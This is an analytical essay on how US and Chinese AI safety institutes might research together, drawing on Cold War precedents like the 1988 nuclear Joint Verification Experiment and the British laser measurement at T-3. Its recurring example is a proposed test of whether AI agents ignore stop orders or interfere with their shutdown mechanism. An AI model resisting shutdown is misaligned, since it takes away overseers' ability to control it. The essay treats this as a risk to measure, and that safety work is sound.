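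The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists some topics as "areas of mutual interest", where developers have little to lose by working together. It uses aviation as a model, since Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information. The topics include thresholds for unacceptable risk, shared incident reporting, standards for how AI agents communicate, and hardware that can prove what a computer is running. Another is a shared filter that removes child abuse material and bioweapon instructions from training data, on the grounds that no developer benefits from having either. That may be too optimistic about bioweapons, because a good filter has to identify what is dangerous, and a very precise one could show people which material to look for.

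Two years earlier, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that American and Chinese experts could discuss without leaking anything sensitive. They worry about proliferation, by which they mean the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with more offensive or dual-use capabilities. They also worry about "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a rival finds out how capable a country's AI is, against that government's wishes. This second worry doesn't quite fit any of Bucknall and colleagues' four risks, because their category for secrets concerns technologies other than AI. The gap is significant for joint tests, because their purpose is to find out what a system does.

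Guest and Williams recommend discussing safety methods that do little to improve performance, such as ways to detect when an AI system is behaving abnormally. They even consider it low-risk to share technical details of evaluations of abilities that could help an AI system evade oversight. However, they are assessing what people might say in a meeting, which reveals less than working together for months. They also leave aside the possibility that attending makes participants easier to spy on.

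*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) instead analyses more than 40 AI policy and corporate governance documents for the risks they discuss, such as poor reliability, and the remedies they propose, such as new institutions. Most definitions of poor reliability would cover agents that ignore a stop order. This analysis is a good way to find subjects that officials and companies already care about, but the documents can't show how much a rival would learn from a joint project.

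Most contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) work in China, though one of its two leaders is at Cambridge. It calls for joint action on evaluations, verification, incident reporting, AI agents and openly released models, and for support to countries with less expertise. It excludes military AI. Incident reporting seems to be a gap, since fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the paper assesses have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

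Bucknall and colleagues, the Singapore group and the World Internet Conference agree on incident reporting and verification. They differ most on evaluations. The World Internet Conference puts them first, and the Singapore group calls better tests of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest that may be critical within months. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations riskier to share than verification or protocols. They differ partly because they are answering different questions, since a test can be urgently needed and also risky to share because of what it reveals.

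The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks because the sources share contributors. Bengio and Bucknall contributed to the Singapore text, which cites their joint paper to support the idea of mutual interest. Xue contributed to both the Singapore text and the World Internet Conference text.

### A test of stopping and a test of bioweapons knowledge

The stop-instruction test needs a more exact design before anyone can rate it. Suppose the institutes run the test in parallel and exchange only the test plan and the scores. Each institute builds a mock file server full of invented documents for the agent to sort. At a random moment, a tester orders the agent to stop, and the software also records whether the agent interferes with the stop mechanism.

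The test plan would mostly codify what both sides already know, much as a protocol does. The Singapore group's companion report on AI agents notes that a Chinese government framework requires "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations, and that both OpenAI and Huawei have rules against agents interfering with their own shutdown.

The test should do little to advance the global frontier, because measuring whether an agent stops doesn't make it more capable. Developers often work hard to raise their scores once a test exists, and here that would be welcome. Reliable stopping could still make agents easier to deploy, which risks complacency.

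Helping the rival is a slightly bigger concern. An agent needs software that gives the model tools and keeps it working on a long job, and better software improves its performance. The institutes could use a simple public setup such as Inspect and keep their best methods to themselves. But a less capable agent may be easier to stop than the best private ones, so the scores could look better than they should.

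An imitation server doesn't expose any real network, but the scores may be sensitive. Guest and Williams warn that a rival who learns of a weakness in a country's AI systems could target it, and an agent that ignores stop orders in certain situations has such a weakness. The institutes could start with models that are already public. There are hardly any opportunities for harm while neither side has access to the other's systems, but a mixed team with access to an unreleased model would create some.

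Suppose the institutes want to test whether a model knows enough to help someone make a biological weapon. To be useful, the questions would have to cover the steps where amateurs usually fail, and the people who know those steps best work in weapons research and biodefence. Together, the questions and marking scheme could amount to part of a manual. They would also show the rival what the other country's specialists know, and perhaps where its defences are weak. Invented files solve this problem for the stop-instruction test, but a test about invented biology wouldn't show whether a model could help make a real weapon.

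Elicitation makes sharing riskier. To find the most harm a model could do, testers may study a version without its usual refusals. Their techniques for getting good answers would be useful to a weapons programme, as would scores showing which models give the best help.

The bioweapons project would expose too many secrets to count as low-risk, though its benefits could be very large. The Singapore group thinks a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years. The two institutes could still share less revealing results, such as how often their models refuse crude requests that contain no specialist knowledge. They could also compare how each government organises its own tests, which Guest and Williams list as a lower-risk topic.

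## How did Cold War rivals do joint nuclear research?

American and Soviet scientists did joint research on nuclear weapons, a subject at least as sensitive as any test of an AI model's knowledge of biology. The work began without trust between the two sides. In 1988 their governments were arguing about how to measure a nuclear explosion, so they let scientists from each country measure one at the other's test site.

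### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in 1974. It limits underground nuclear tests to a yield, or energy release, of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither ratified the treaty for 16 years, although both said they were observing it. To check Soviet tests, the United States relied mainly on seismic stations outside the Soviet Union, and during the 1980s it repeatedly accused the Soviets of "likely" violations.

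In *The Politics of Verification* (1993), van der Vink and Paine trace these accusations to a cautious statistical choice. Seismologists average the strength of the waves at many stations to get a magnitude, then convert it into a yield with an equation of the form

$$m = A + B \log q + \text{bias correction}$$

where $m$ is the magnitude, $q$ is the yield in kilotons, and $A$ and $B$ are constants that come from past explosions of known yield. The bias correction allows for differences in rock. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so an explosion there looks smaller from abroad than an equal one at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. American scientists had seen how much this matters in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

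In 1977 the scientific panel that advised the US Air Force's monitoring centre agreed unanimously that estimates of Soviet tests needed such a correction. To be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, the panel recommended a correction about half as large as the data indicated. This meant that legal tests near the limit could look like violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would produce.

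The obvious remedy was for the two sides to exchange the true yields of some past tests, so that each could fit the formula to the rock at the other's test site. The treaty already provided for this exchange, but only after ratification. Some senators were reluctant to ratify it while they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The two sides did not exchange yields until June 1988, more than 12 years after the limit took effect.

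President Reagan wanted to measure the size of nuclear tests on site. In the American method, CORRTEX, technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and a recorder measures how quickly it shortens over a few milliseconds. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the cable shortens more quickly. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported before the experiment that the Soviets preferred to measure tremors from many miles away.

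Chemists can also work out the yield from the radioactive products of the explosion. But they may need to know something about the bomb's design to do this precisely, and the results can reveal more about that design (Lamb 1988, *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*). This is partly why governments don't usually consider the method for monitoring treaties.

American officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of 2 and CORRTEX to within a factor of 1.3. A factor of 2 means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test has only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the chance that two such tests would both measure within the legal limit is 1 in 1,600, according to Lamb. Defense Department witnesses made cheating sound easy by telling Congress that, given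 this uncertainty, a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300.

Combining independent measurements reduces the random error. If each of $Z$ methods is accurate to within a factor $K$, together they are accurate to within a factor

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

so three kinds of seismic wave, each good to a factor of 2, give a factor of about 1.5. Calibrating the site helps too. Lamb puts the best seismic methods at about 1.3 after calibration, which is as good as the claim for CORRTEX.

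CORRTEX also had weaknesses. Near the treaty limit, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The factor of 1.3 came from only four experiments, all in Nevada. In effect, officials were comparing CORRTEX used with the host's full help to seismology done with almost none.

In September 1987, US Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed in principle on a joint experiment to measure nuclear explosions, but not on the method. By December they had agreed that each side would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, after planning visits in January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The final agreement, which the two men signed in Moscow in May 1988, provided for one explosion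 in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, to be measured using both sides' methods.

The two governments could work together while wanting different results. On the day of the Nevada test, the US government said it hoped the experiment would give the Soviets the information they needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). The Soviets wanted to prove that their own method was accurate.

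Each team brought its own equipment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* describes an American transport plane landing near Semipalatinsk, where someone reportedly asked whether this was war. A file list at the National Archives gives some idea of the rules. It includes inventories, a security briefing, rules of conduct, a memo on "intrusiveness issues" and a preliminary evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device". The list doesn't explain the device, but a cable ten metres from a bomb could presumably pick up more than the speed of the shock wave, and the host would want to block any other data. Engineers later applied a similar idea to warheads in information barriers, which measure something secret and release only an agreed answer.

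The Nevada explosion, on 17 August 1988, mildly embarrassed the Americans. Press reports put the CORRTEX readings at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons from a distance, as planned. The State Department insisted that the test was within the limit. It may well have been, since the highest CORRTEX reading was only 16% above the Soviet figure and the method's claimed error was about 30%. But one explosion was hardly enough to show which method was better. Seismologists who recorded the Soviet explosion in September at four stations within 750 kilometres put it at about 120 kilotons.

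Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. The Soviet government agreed to release the yields of its explosion and of five earlier tests, but the US government refused. Researchers had to use yields for other explosions, which a Soviet journal published in 1989. Instruments in Norway had recorded suitable seismic waves from four of these explosions, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures. The sample is small, but it supports the view that seismology was as accurate as CORRTEX.

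The experiment led to the treaty's verification protocol, which the two presidents signed in June 1990. The protocol lets each country measure the other's larger tests on site and use seismic stations inside the other country. The US Senate consented unanimously to the treaty that September. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the confidence-building steps the scientists developed made ratification possible.

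Van der Vink and Paine are more sceptical. They argue that the dispute suited American officials who opposed a complete test ban, because CORRTEX needs advance preparation at a known site and can't detect a secret test. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted such a ban, but a former Pentagon official described the same strategy in 1988. The experiment probably removed the stated objection to the treaty without doing much to limit testing. The two countries had set off about 500 underground explosions while the treaty waited for ratification.

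A modern protocol could copy the clause that let both sides measure the same event with their own instruments. In the stop-instruction test, each institute could write its own test software, and they could run both versions on the same agent without first agreeing on which was better. If the two versions gave different success rates, the institutes would know to look for the cause in the software.

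The comparison with AI is weakest on ownership. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments controlled the bombs, test sites and laboratories, so two ministers could commit all of them by signing an agreement. Private companies own most of the leading AI models. AI is also harder to check from abroad, because a foreign institute can't observe an unreleased AI agent unless the developer lets it, whereas the Soviets could use seismic waves to check an American explosion from a distance.

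### A British laser in Moscow

In August 1968, at a conference in Novosibirsk, Soviet physicists reported that plasma in their T-3 machine had reached 10 million degrees and stayed confined for more than 10 milliseconds. Plasma is gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, and fusion researchers must keep it hot long enough for atomic nuclei to merge. T-3 was a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds the plasma in place with magnetic fields. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, the figures were ten times better than those of any other fusion machine, and hard to believe.

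Lev Artsimovich, who led fusion research at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, suggested to Bas Pease, the director of Culham Laboratory in England, that a British team measure the temperature independently. The Soviets could have their result confirmed, and the British could give a high-profile trial to a laser technique they had been using on plasmas for five years. By December the UK Atomic Energy Authority had assembled its team, and in the spring of 1969 four scientists and a technician set up at the Kurchatov with five tonnes of equipment.

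ITER's *August 1968* notes that governments had declassified fusion research about ten years earlier. But the institute also housed the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. Mike Forrest, one of the British scientists, remembers occasionally seeing sophisticated equipment that the team took to be military.

To measure the plasma's temperature, the team fired a laser into it and analysed the light that the electrons scattered. Moving electrons shift the wavelength of the light, so a wider spread of wavelengths means a higher temperature. The team had to open the ring and fit windows to let the beam in. Forrest also recalls, in ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War*, that the generators powering T-3 shook the floor, because the sand beneath the concrete had sunk and left it to vibrate like a drum skin. The team needed vibration-proof mountings for the laser, and the Soviets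 grew impatient.

The breakthrough came on 22 July 1969, when a team member recorded a temperature of 1,000 electronvolts, or nearly 12 million degrees, in a notebook. By early August the team had tried to measure about 88 plasma shots. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) appeared in *Nature* that November, with a Soviet physicist, V. V. Sannikov, among its authors. It reports temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or roughly 1 to 12 million degrees, at densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹³ electrons per cubic centimetre. These results agreed with those from other techniques wherever a direct comparison was possible. According to ITER, most of the readings were around 10 million degrees.

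Princeton immediately decided to convert its own fusion machine into a tokamak. Six months later the converted machine matched the T-3 results. Other laboratories in the United States, France, Japan and Germany also switched to tokamaks. UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow* calls the emergence of the tokamak a huge boost for fusion research. The ITER and UKAEA accounts celebrate their organisations' own history and rely a good deal on Forrest's memories, but Princeton's result is independent evidence that the Soviet results were right.

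American physicists changed course because of a measurement that British physicists had made in Moscow. In a US-China project, each side might sometimes accept visiting researchers from a third country's institute more readily than researchers from its rival, provided that both sides trusted the institute's methods.

AI safety protocols should copy the T-3 arrangement, in which the visitors brought the instrument and the hosts adapted the machine to fit it. A second reading from a Soviet instrument would have convinced far fewer people. In the stop-instruction test, the hosts would let the visitors install their own software to record what the agent does after it is told to stop.

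Artsimovich invited the British to check the results from the Soviet T-3 tokamak because he expected them to confirm a triumph. An AI company whose agents ignore stop orders has much less reason to invite outsiders in. The British also couldn't have taken T-3 home, and Princeton had to rebuild a large machine to get the same plasma. A visitor who copies an AI model's weights has the whole model, and copying them takes almost no effort or money.

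### Sharing the idea of a lock

Permissive action links are code locks on nuclear weapons. The United States began fitting them to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviets to have something similar. To help them, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. The two countries had no agreement about this help, and no team travelled with equipment.

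Accounts differ on how much the Americans gave away. Bucknall and colleagues refer to "basic designs", while Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studied such transfers in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), says the Americans shared a general concept. McNaughton's speech fits Ding's version better, since an official is unlikely to have presented a secret design to a public audience. Soviet engineers who heard about the concept would still have had to invent their own lock. It's also hard to show that they built one because of the American hint, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want tight control over their weapons.

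Ding compares this case with three later ones. From the mid-1990s the United States worked closely with Russia on the safety and security of nuclear weapons. It declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s, and with Pakistan after that country's 1998 nuclear tests. Political relations don't explain this pattern very well, because the Soviet Union in 1962 was a far more dangerous enemy than China or Pakistan was in the 1990s.

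Ding attributes this to the technology itself. The early locks were simple, but later versions were complex and sat deeper inside the warhead, so explaining them could reveal the warhead's design. Engineers also have to pass on much of the practical knowledge about complex devices in person, which requires a good deal of trust between laboratories. American and Russian weapons scientists had been building that trust since 1988.

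Press reporting partly supports Ding's explanation. In 2007, David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* that some American officials had opposed giving the locks to Pakistan because it might learn too much about American weapons, and that the same worry had prevented sharing them with China. They also reported that Pakistani officials suspected American technology might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads. Ding focuses mainly on the giver's risks and says less about why a recipient might refuse. Four cases are also too few to separate the effect of complexity from the effects of law or domestic politics.

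Under a modern protocol, the parties could likewise share what a safeguard does but keep its inner workings secret. For example, the American institute might tell the Chinese one that stop orders work better when separate software cuts off an agent's tools than when they depend on the model to stop itself, without sharing its code.

With AI, a concept is often much closer to a finished product. Competent programmers might turn that one sentence into working software within days, then copy it to every agent they run. Other safeguards are more like the later locks than the early ones, because they exist only as behaviour a model learned in training, spread through its weights. Sharing one of those could require detailed information about how the developer trains its models, and the method would usually belong to a private company.

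### Work between the weapons laboratories

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada in 1988, said the main result of the Joint Verification Experiment was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. The acquaintance proved useful when he became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed. American officials worried then that thieves might steal poorly guarded uranium and plutonium, and that unpaid weapons scientists might sell their skills abroad.

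In 1988 ministers signed an agreement that scientists then carried out. In the 1990s American and Russian laboratories took much more of the initiative. Their directors exchanged visits early in 1992, and their scientists began joint experiments in basic physics. From 1994 they also worked on protecting nuclear material. American laboratories signed contracts with Russian institutes for specific work and paid for the results.

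In 2018, Russian veterans of the 1988 experiment wrote to Siegfried Hecker, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it took place. In their letter, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, they said that the contacts begun in 1988 had involved thousands of scientists on both sides, in civilian as well as defence work. Hecker replied that they had worked together for more than 20 years. These are the recollections of people who wanted the cooperation to resume, and the number of scientists involved is a poor measure of how much safety improved. The fences, radiation detectors and better record-keeping that the programme brought to Russian nuclear sites are more solid results.

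The cooperation broke down soon after a high point in 2013, when the American and Russian nuclear agencies sent delegations to Nevada to celebrate the experiment's 25th anniversary and the two governments signed a new agreement on nuclear research. Russia annexed Crimea the following spring. The United States then suspended many contacts between the laboratories, and Russia ended most of the joint security work at its sites late in 2014. In October 2016 Russia also suspended the new research agreement. By then it could pay for its own nuclear security and had tired of being treated as an aid recipient. Neither government officially acknowledged the experiment's 30th anniversary in 2018.

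The programme's small contracts, each with a defined product and a payment on delivery, would be worth copying. Two institutes could agree on a single set of stop-instruction runs, finish it, and then decide whether to do another. If relations broke down partway through a set, they would lose that set but keep the earlier results.

The main difference with AI is that Chinese developers don't need American money, as Russian institutes badly did in the 1990s. Their American competitors also have commercial reasons not to work closely with them. Ending a joint AI project would be more complicated too, because each side could keep perfect copies of the other's test files, whereas the fences stayed in Russia when the Americans left. The contract would therefore have to list the files each institute must delete when the work ends, though neither could be certain that the other had complied.

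## When do research arrangements between rivals succeed?

The 1988 nuclear experiment led to a verification protocol within two years. The laboratory work that grew out of it lasted two decades, then collapsed over Crimea. Whether either project succeeded depends on the measure. Success could mean that the partners did the work they had agreed on, that somebody used the result, or that the arrangement survived a political crisis.

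An arrangement can easily succeed by one measure and fail by another. Two institutes could finish the stop-instruction test on time, and every developer could still ignore it. They could also persuade a developer to fix its agents after the first set of runs, then lose the project a month later when one government expels the other's diplomats.

### Four civil cases

In May 1972 the American and Soviet governments agreed to dock an Apollo spacecraft with a Soyuz. The two craft met in orbit on 17 July 1975 and stayed together for about two days, while three Americans and two Soviets visited each other's cabins. Apollo carried low-pressure oxygen and Soyuz carried something closer to ordinary air, so the Americans built an airlock to go between them. Earlier docking systems had a probe on one craft and a socket on the other. For this flight the engineers agreed on an interface with two matching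 halves, and each country built its own half without needing the designs of the other's rockets.

The flight went well, but the two countries made little use of the result for 20 years. The Reagan administration let the space agreement lapse in 1982, after the Polish government imposed martial law. An American craft didn't dock with a Russian one again until 1995, when the shuttle *Atlantis* reached the Mir station using a docking mechanism developed from the 1975 one.

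Smallpox eradication did better on all three measures. The Soviet Union proposed it to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958, and an intensified campaign began in 1967, when 10 to 15 million people a year were still catching the disease. The Soviets donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. An American, D. A. Henderson, ran the campaign from Geneva, and American teams worked in about 20 countries in West and Central Africa. The work continued through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

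The smallpox eradication campaign, the most successful joint health project of the Cold War, may also have secretly supplied the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that a Soviet medical team sent to India in 1967 had brought home a particularly virulent strain of smallpox, which the programme then developed as a weapon.

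Indonesia's dispute over bird flu was between a poorer country and the richer ones that made vaccines, so it is only loosely a case of rivalry. Countries had long sent flu samples to WHO laboratories for free. Early in 2007, a year that ended with Indonesia's recorded deaths from the H5N1 virus above 90, the country announced that it had stopped. Its health minister objected that foreign companies were using Indonesian samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. After four years of negotiations, WHO members adopted a framework in 2011 under which countries share samples in return for benefits. Companies that use the WHO network together pay about $28 million a year, half the network's running costs. Vaccine makers that receive samples also sign contracts in which they may, for example, promise the WHO at least 10% of their output in a pandemic.

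The US-China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) is the closest precedent for a joint programme between today's rivals. According to CERC, Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced it in November 2009 as a $150 million project, and an American cabinet secretary and two senior Chinese officials signed its founding protocol. Teams began work in 2011 on cleaner coal, cleaner vehicles and buildings that use less energy, and each government paid its own researchers.

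The most thorough independent review is *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The auditors looked closely at intellectual property (IP) because the Department of Energy had expected problems with it. The department worried most about background IP, the inventions and know-how a partner develops outside the joint project. It required agreements on who owned what, gave each research area a written plan for managing its technology, and ran IP workshops that drew an estimated 1,177 participants.

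The participants whom GAO interviewed reported no significant problems with these rules, but in the first five years American participants shared background IP with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects. Lewis (2014), in *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration*, found that CERC was producing new intellectual property, but that very little of it came from work that Americans and Chinese did together. Many participants said the plan had eased their worries, though few had tested whether it worked. The rules seem to have reassured companies enough to join CERC without making them comfortable sharing their IP.

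An AI protocol would probably run into the same problem, since the software around a company's agent is background IP too.

By the end of 2015, CERC had produced 44 significant research results, 26 patent applications and 15 products on the market, with $47.5 million in American government commitments. It's hard to tell whether that is good. The Department of Energy tracked 36 performance measures and considered 19 of them important, but GAO found that none of the 19 had a target to compare results against. Officials replied, fairly, that nobody can know in advance what a research programme will discover.

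Targets don't help much if they are badly chosen. A climate programme in the same audit aimed to avoid 200,078 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions through 2030, but its early projections came to 14 million tonnes, about 70 times as much. It had also trained 48 of a planned 900 people, with a year or more still to go. The State Department had negotiated a general goal with China, constructive cooperation on climate change, but it chose these measures alone and didn't share the results, so the two partners had no agreed way to judge their progress. Two AI institutes could avoid this by writing into the project agreement what each expects to do with the scores.

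Some of CERC's results were clearly useful. The coal team took data from a Chinese power plant that was capturing its carbon dioxide, modelled the same system in an American plant, and found that capture could cost significantly less than first estimated. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, also reviewed the coal work fairly positively. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S.-China Clean Coal Work Promising, Can Improve, WRI Says* (2016) reports that the institute credited the team with joint articles, patents and products, but thought its inner workings needed improvement. American officials told the auditors that trust built through CERC helped produce the two presidents' joint climate announcement of November 2014. That may be true, but the officials were describing their own programme, and nobody can measure how much that trust contributed.

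CERC continued when relations got worse. The governments renewed it in 2014, and the second phase was to run from 2016 to 2020, according to the World Resources Institute's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration*. The trade war started during that phase, in 2018. A summary of benefits from the buildings team, CERC-BEE (2021), suggests that at least this part of CERC continued until the phase ended. The governments did not start a third phase.

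### When checking reveals too much

Political scientists have studied arms control between rivals far more than joint research. Unlike an arms control agreement, a research agreement forbids nothing and only commits the partners to do something. But either may require a state to show a rival things it would rather hide.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals run expensive arms races when they could usually reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits. They think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. They argue that states also hesitate because inspectors see things unrelated to compliance. An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to deter cheating while keeping the inspected state secure.

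The need for transparency can be written as an inequality. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, a state will keep its promise not to arm if

$$\bigl(\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)\bigr) \times S \ge \lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the probability that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the probability that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, which the state loses if it is caught. $G$ is what the state gains from having the weapon, and $k$ is what the effort costs.

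Suppose the effort costs 0.5 units and has a 20% chance of bringing a gain of 10, while the agreement is worth 2. The right side is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5. For the left side to match it, monitors must catch about 69% of efforts. If the weapon brought a gain of only 6, they would need to catch 19%.

Security limits how much access each side can allow. With enough access, the monitoring side would gain more by attacking, or by building weapons aimed at the weak points it has seen, than by keeping the agreement. If that happens at a detection rate of 50%, the first agreement in the example is impossible because it needs 69%, but the second is still possible because it needs well under 50%.

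Fairly light checks may be enough for joint safety research, because cheating would bring an institute much less than a secret weapon would. An institute could cheat on the stop-instruction test by submitting an unusually obedient version of its agent or by making up the score. It would gain a better reputation and perhaps a more relaxed rival. Light checks would no longer be enough if governments started to use the score to decide where each agent could be sold.

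Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Almost all the obstruction took place at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's safety, such as his palaces. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

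Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship takes years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Checking aircraft would have required inspectors inside factories, and Britain, whose stocks of war material were dangerously low, refused. The minister in charge of the navy did not want foreigners to see "the bareness of the cupboard". AI developers may likewise refuse outside testers to hide that a model is worse than they have claimed.

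The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. By 1987 the two sides had agreed to more limited inspections. These included an early information barrier at one missile factory, a sensor that would show whether a missile coming out was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

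Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. But that is a share of military effort, and it comes from a handful of rivalries that they chose. They also have to judge the severity of the security problem from officials' statements, and an official who dislikes an agreement has a reason to cite security. In the missile case, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The risk became acceptable partly because different people were assessing it.

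The theory also suggests some solutions. States can hand the monitoring to a third party, though Iraq's experience shows why a state might not trust one. They can also limit an agreement to things each can check without the other's help, such as a battleship in an open dockyard. The closest equivalent in AI is a model whose weights are public.

### Telling civil from military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to predict which technologies make agreements between rivals hardest, based on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and what they see reveals more about a state's other activities when the technology is widely used.

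The study covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, from firearms to cyber weapons. It has 29 cases because a few of these technologies changed over time.

| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles from 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, such as warships. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. |
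| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. Agreement is possible with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, such as drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements. |

Nuclear technology shows why the number of uses matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so monitors have to go inside. But an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials objected to inspections in 1967, they were worried about industrial espionage in the nuclear business, which was a risk they could accept.

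Space technology moved into the worst category during the 1970s, partly because of docking. A spacecraft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The United States refused, and couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds in the 1980s.

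The United States and the Soviet Union had docked spacecraft in orbit only three years before the first of these talks. Apollo-Soyuz was possible because neither side had to prove anything about its other spacecraft. Together, the mission and the talks are probably the best evidence that rivals can do research together on a technology they cannot agree to limit.

The history of missile limits shows how hard it is to test these theories. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limit them in the 1970s. Coe and Jane Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman, writing with Volpe, instead credits a change in the missiles, which had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like the rockets that launched spacecraft. Both changes probably helped, and a single case can't show which one mattered more.

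Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst category and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian AI systems look alike from outside, and an inspector who could read the code might learn about many other products and weapons. This seems plausible, but AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. Their rules exclude anything that merely improves other weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They are therefore extending a pattern from five cases to a technology that their own rules might have excluded. States did agree to a treaty on one of the five, biotechnology, but it is badly flawed and nobody can verify compliance.

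They also suggest setting rules for behaviour instead of capabilities. The disadvantage is that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done, though a test can catch some bad behaviour earlier. The stop-instruction test fits this approach quite well because it records what an agent does, and nobody has to decide whether the agent is civilian or military.

### What tension did to ordinary scientific work

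The best measurements of how a political crisis affects research concern scientists who had no joint programme to protect them. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Many of its cases against academics turned out to concern undisclosed ties to China rather than spying. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, also investigated scientists over undisclosed foreign links.

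*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare American scientists who had collaborators in China with those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. This is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because anything that hurt all international work would affect both groups. After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than the others, especially after accounting for how influential their papers were. The decline was larger in fields that had received more NIH money and had more American and Chinese co-authors.

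*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2024) studied careers as well as papers. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States became 2% to 6% less productive. Researchers in China began to cite American work much less, while Americans cited Chinese work as often as before. These changes began before the China Initiative, so they measure the effect of general tension, not of one programme.

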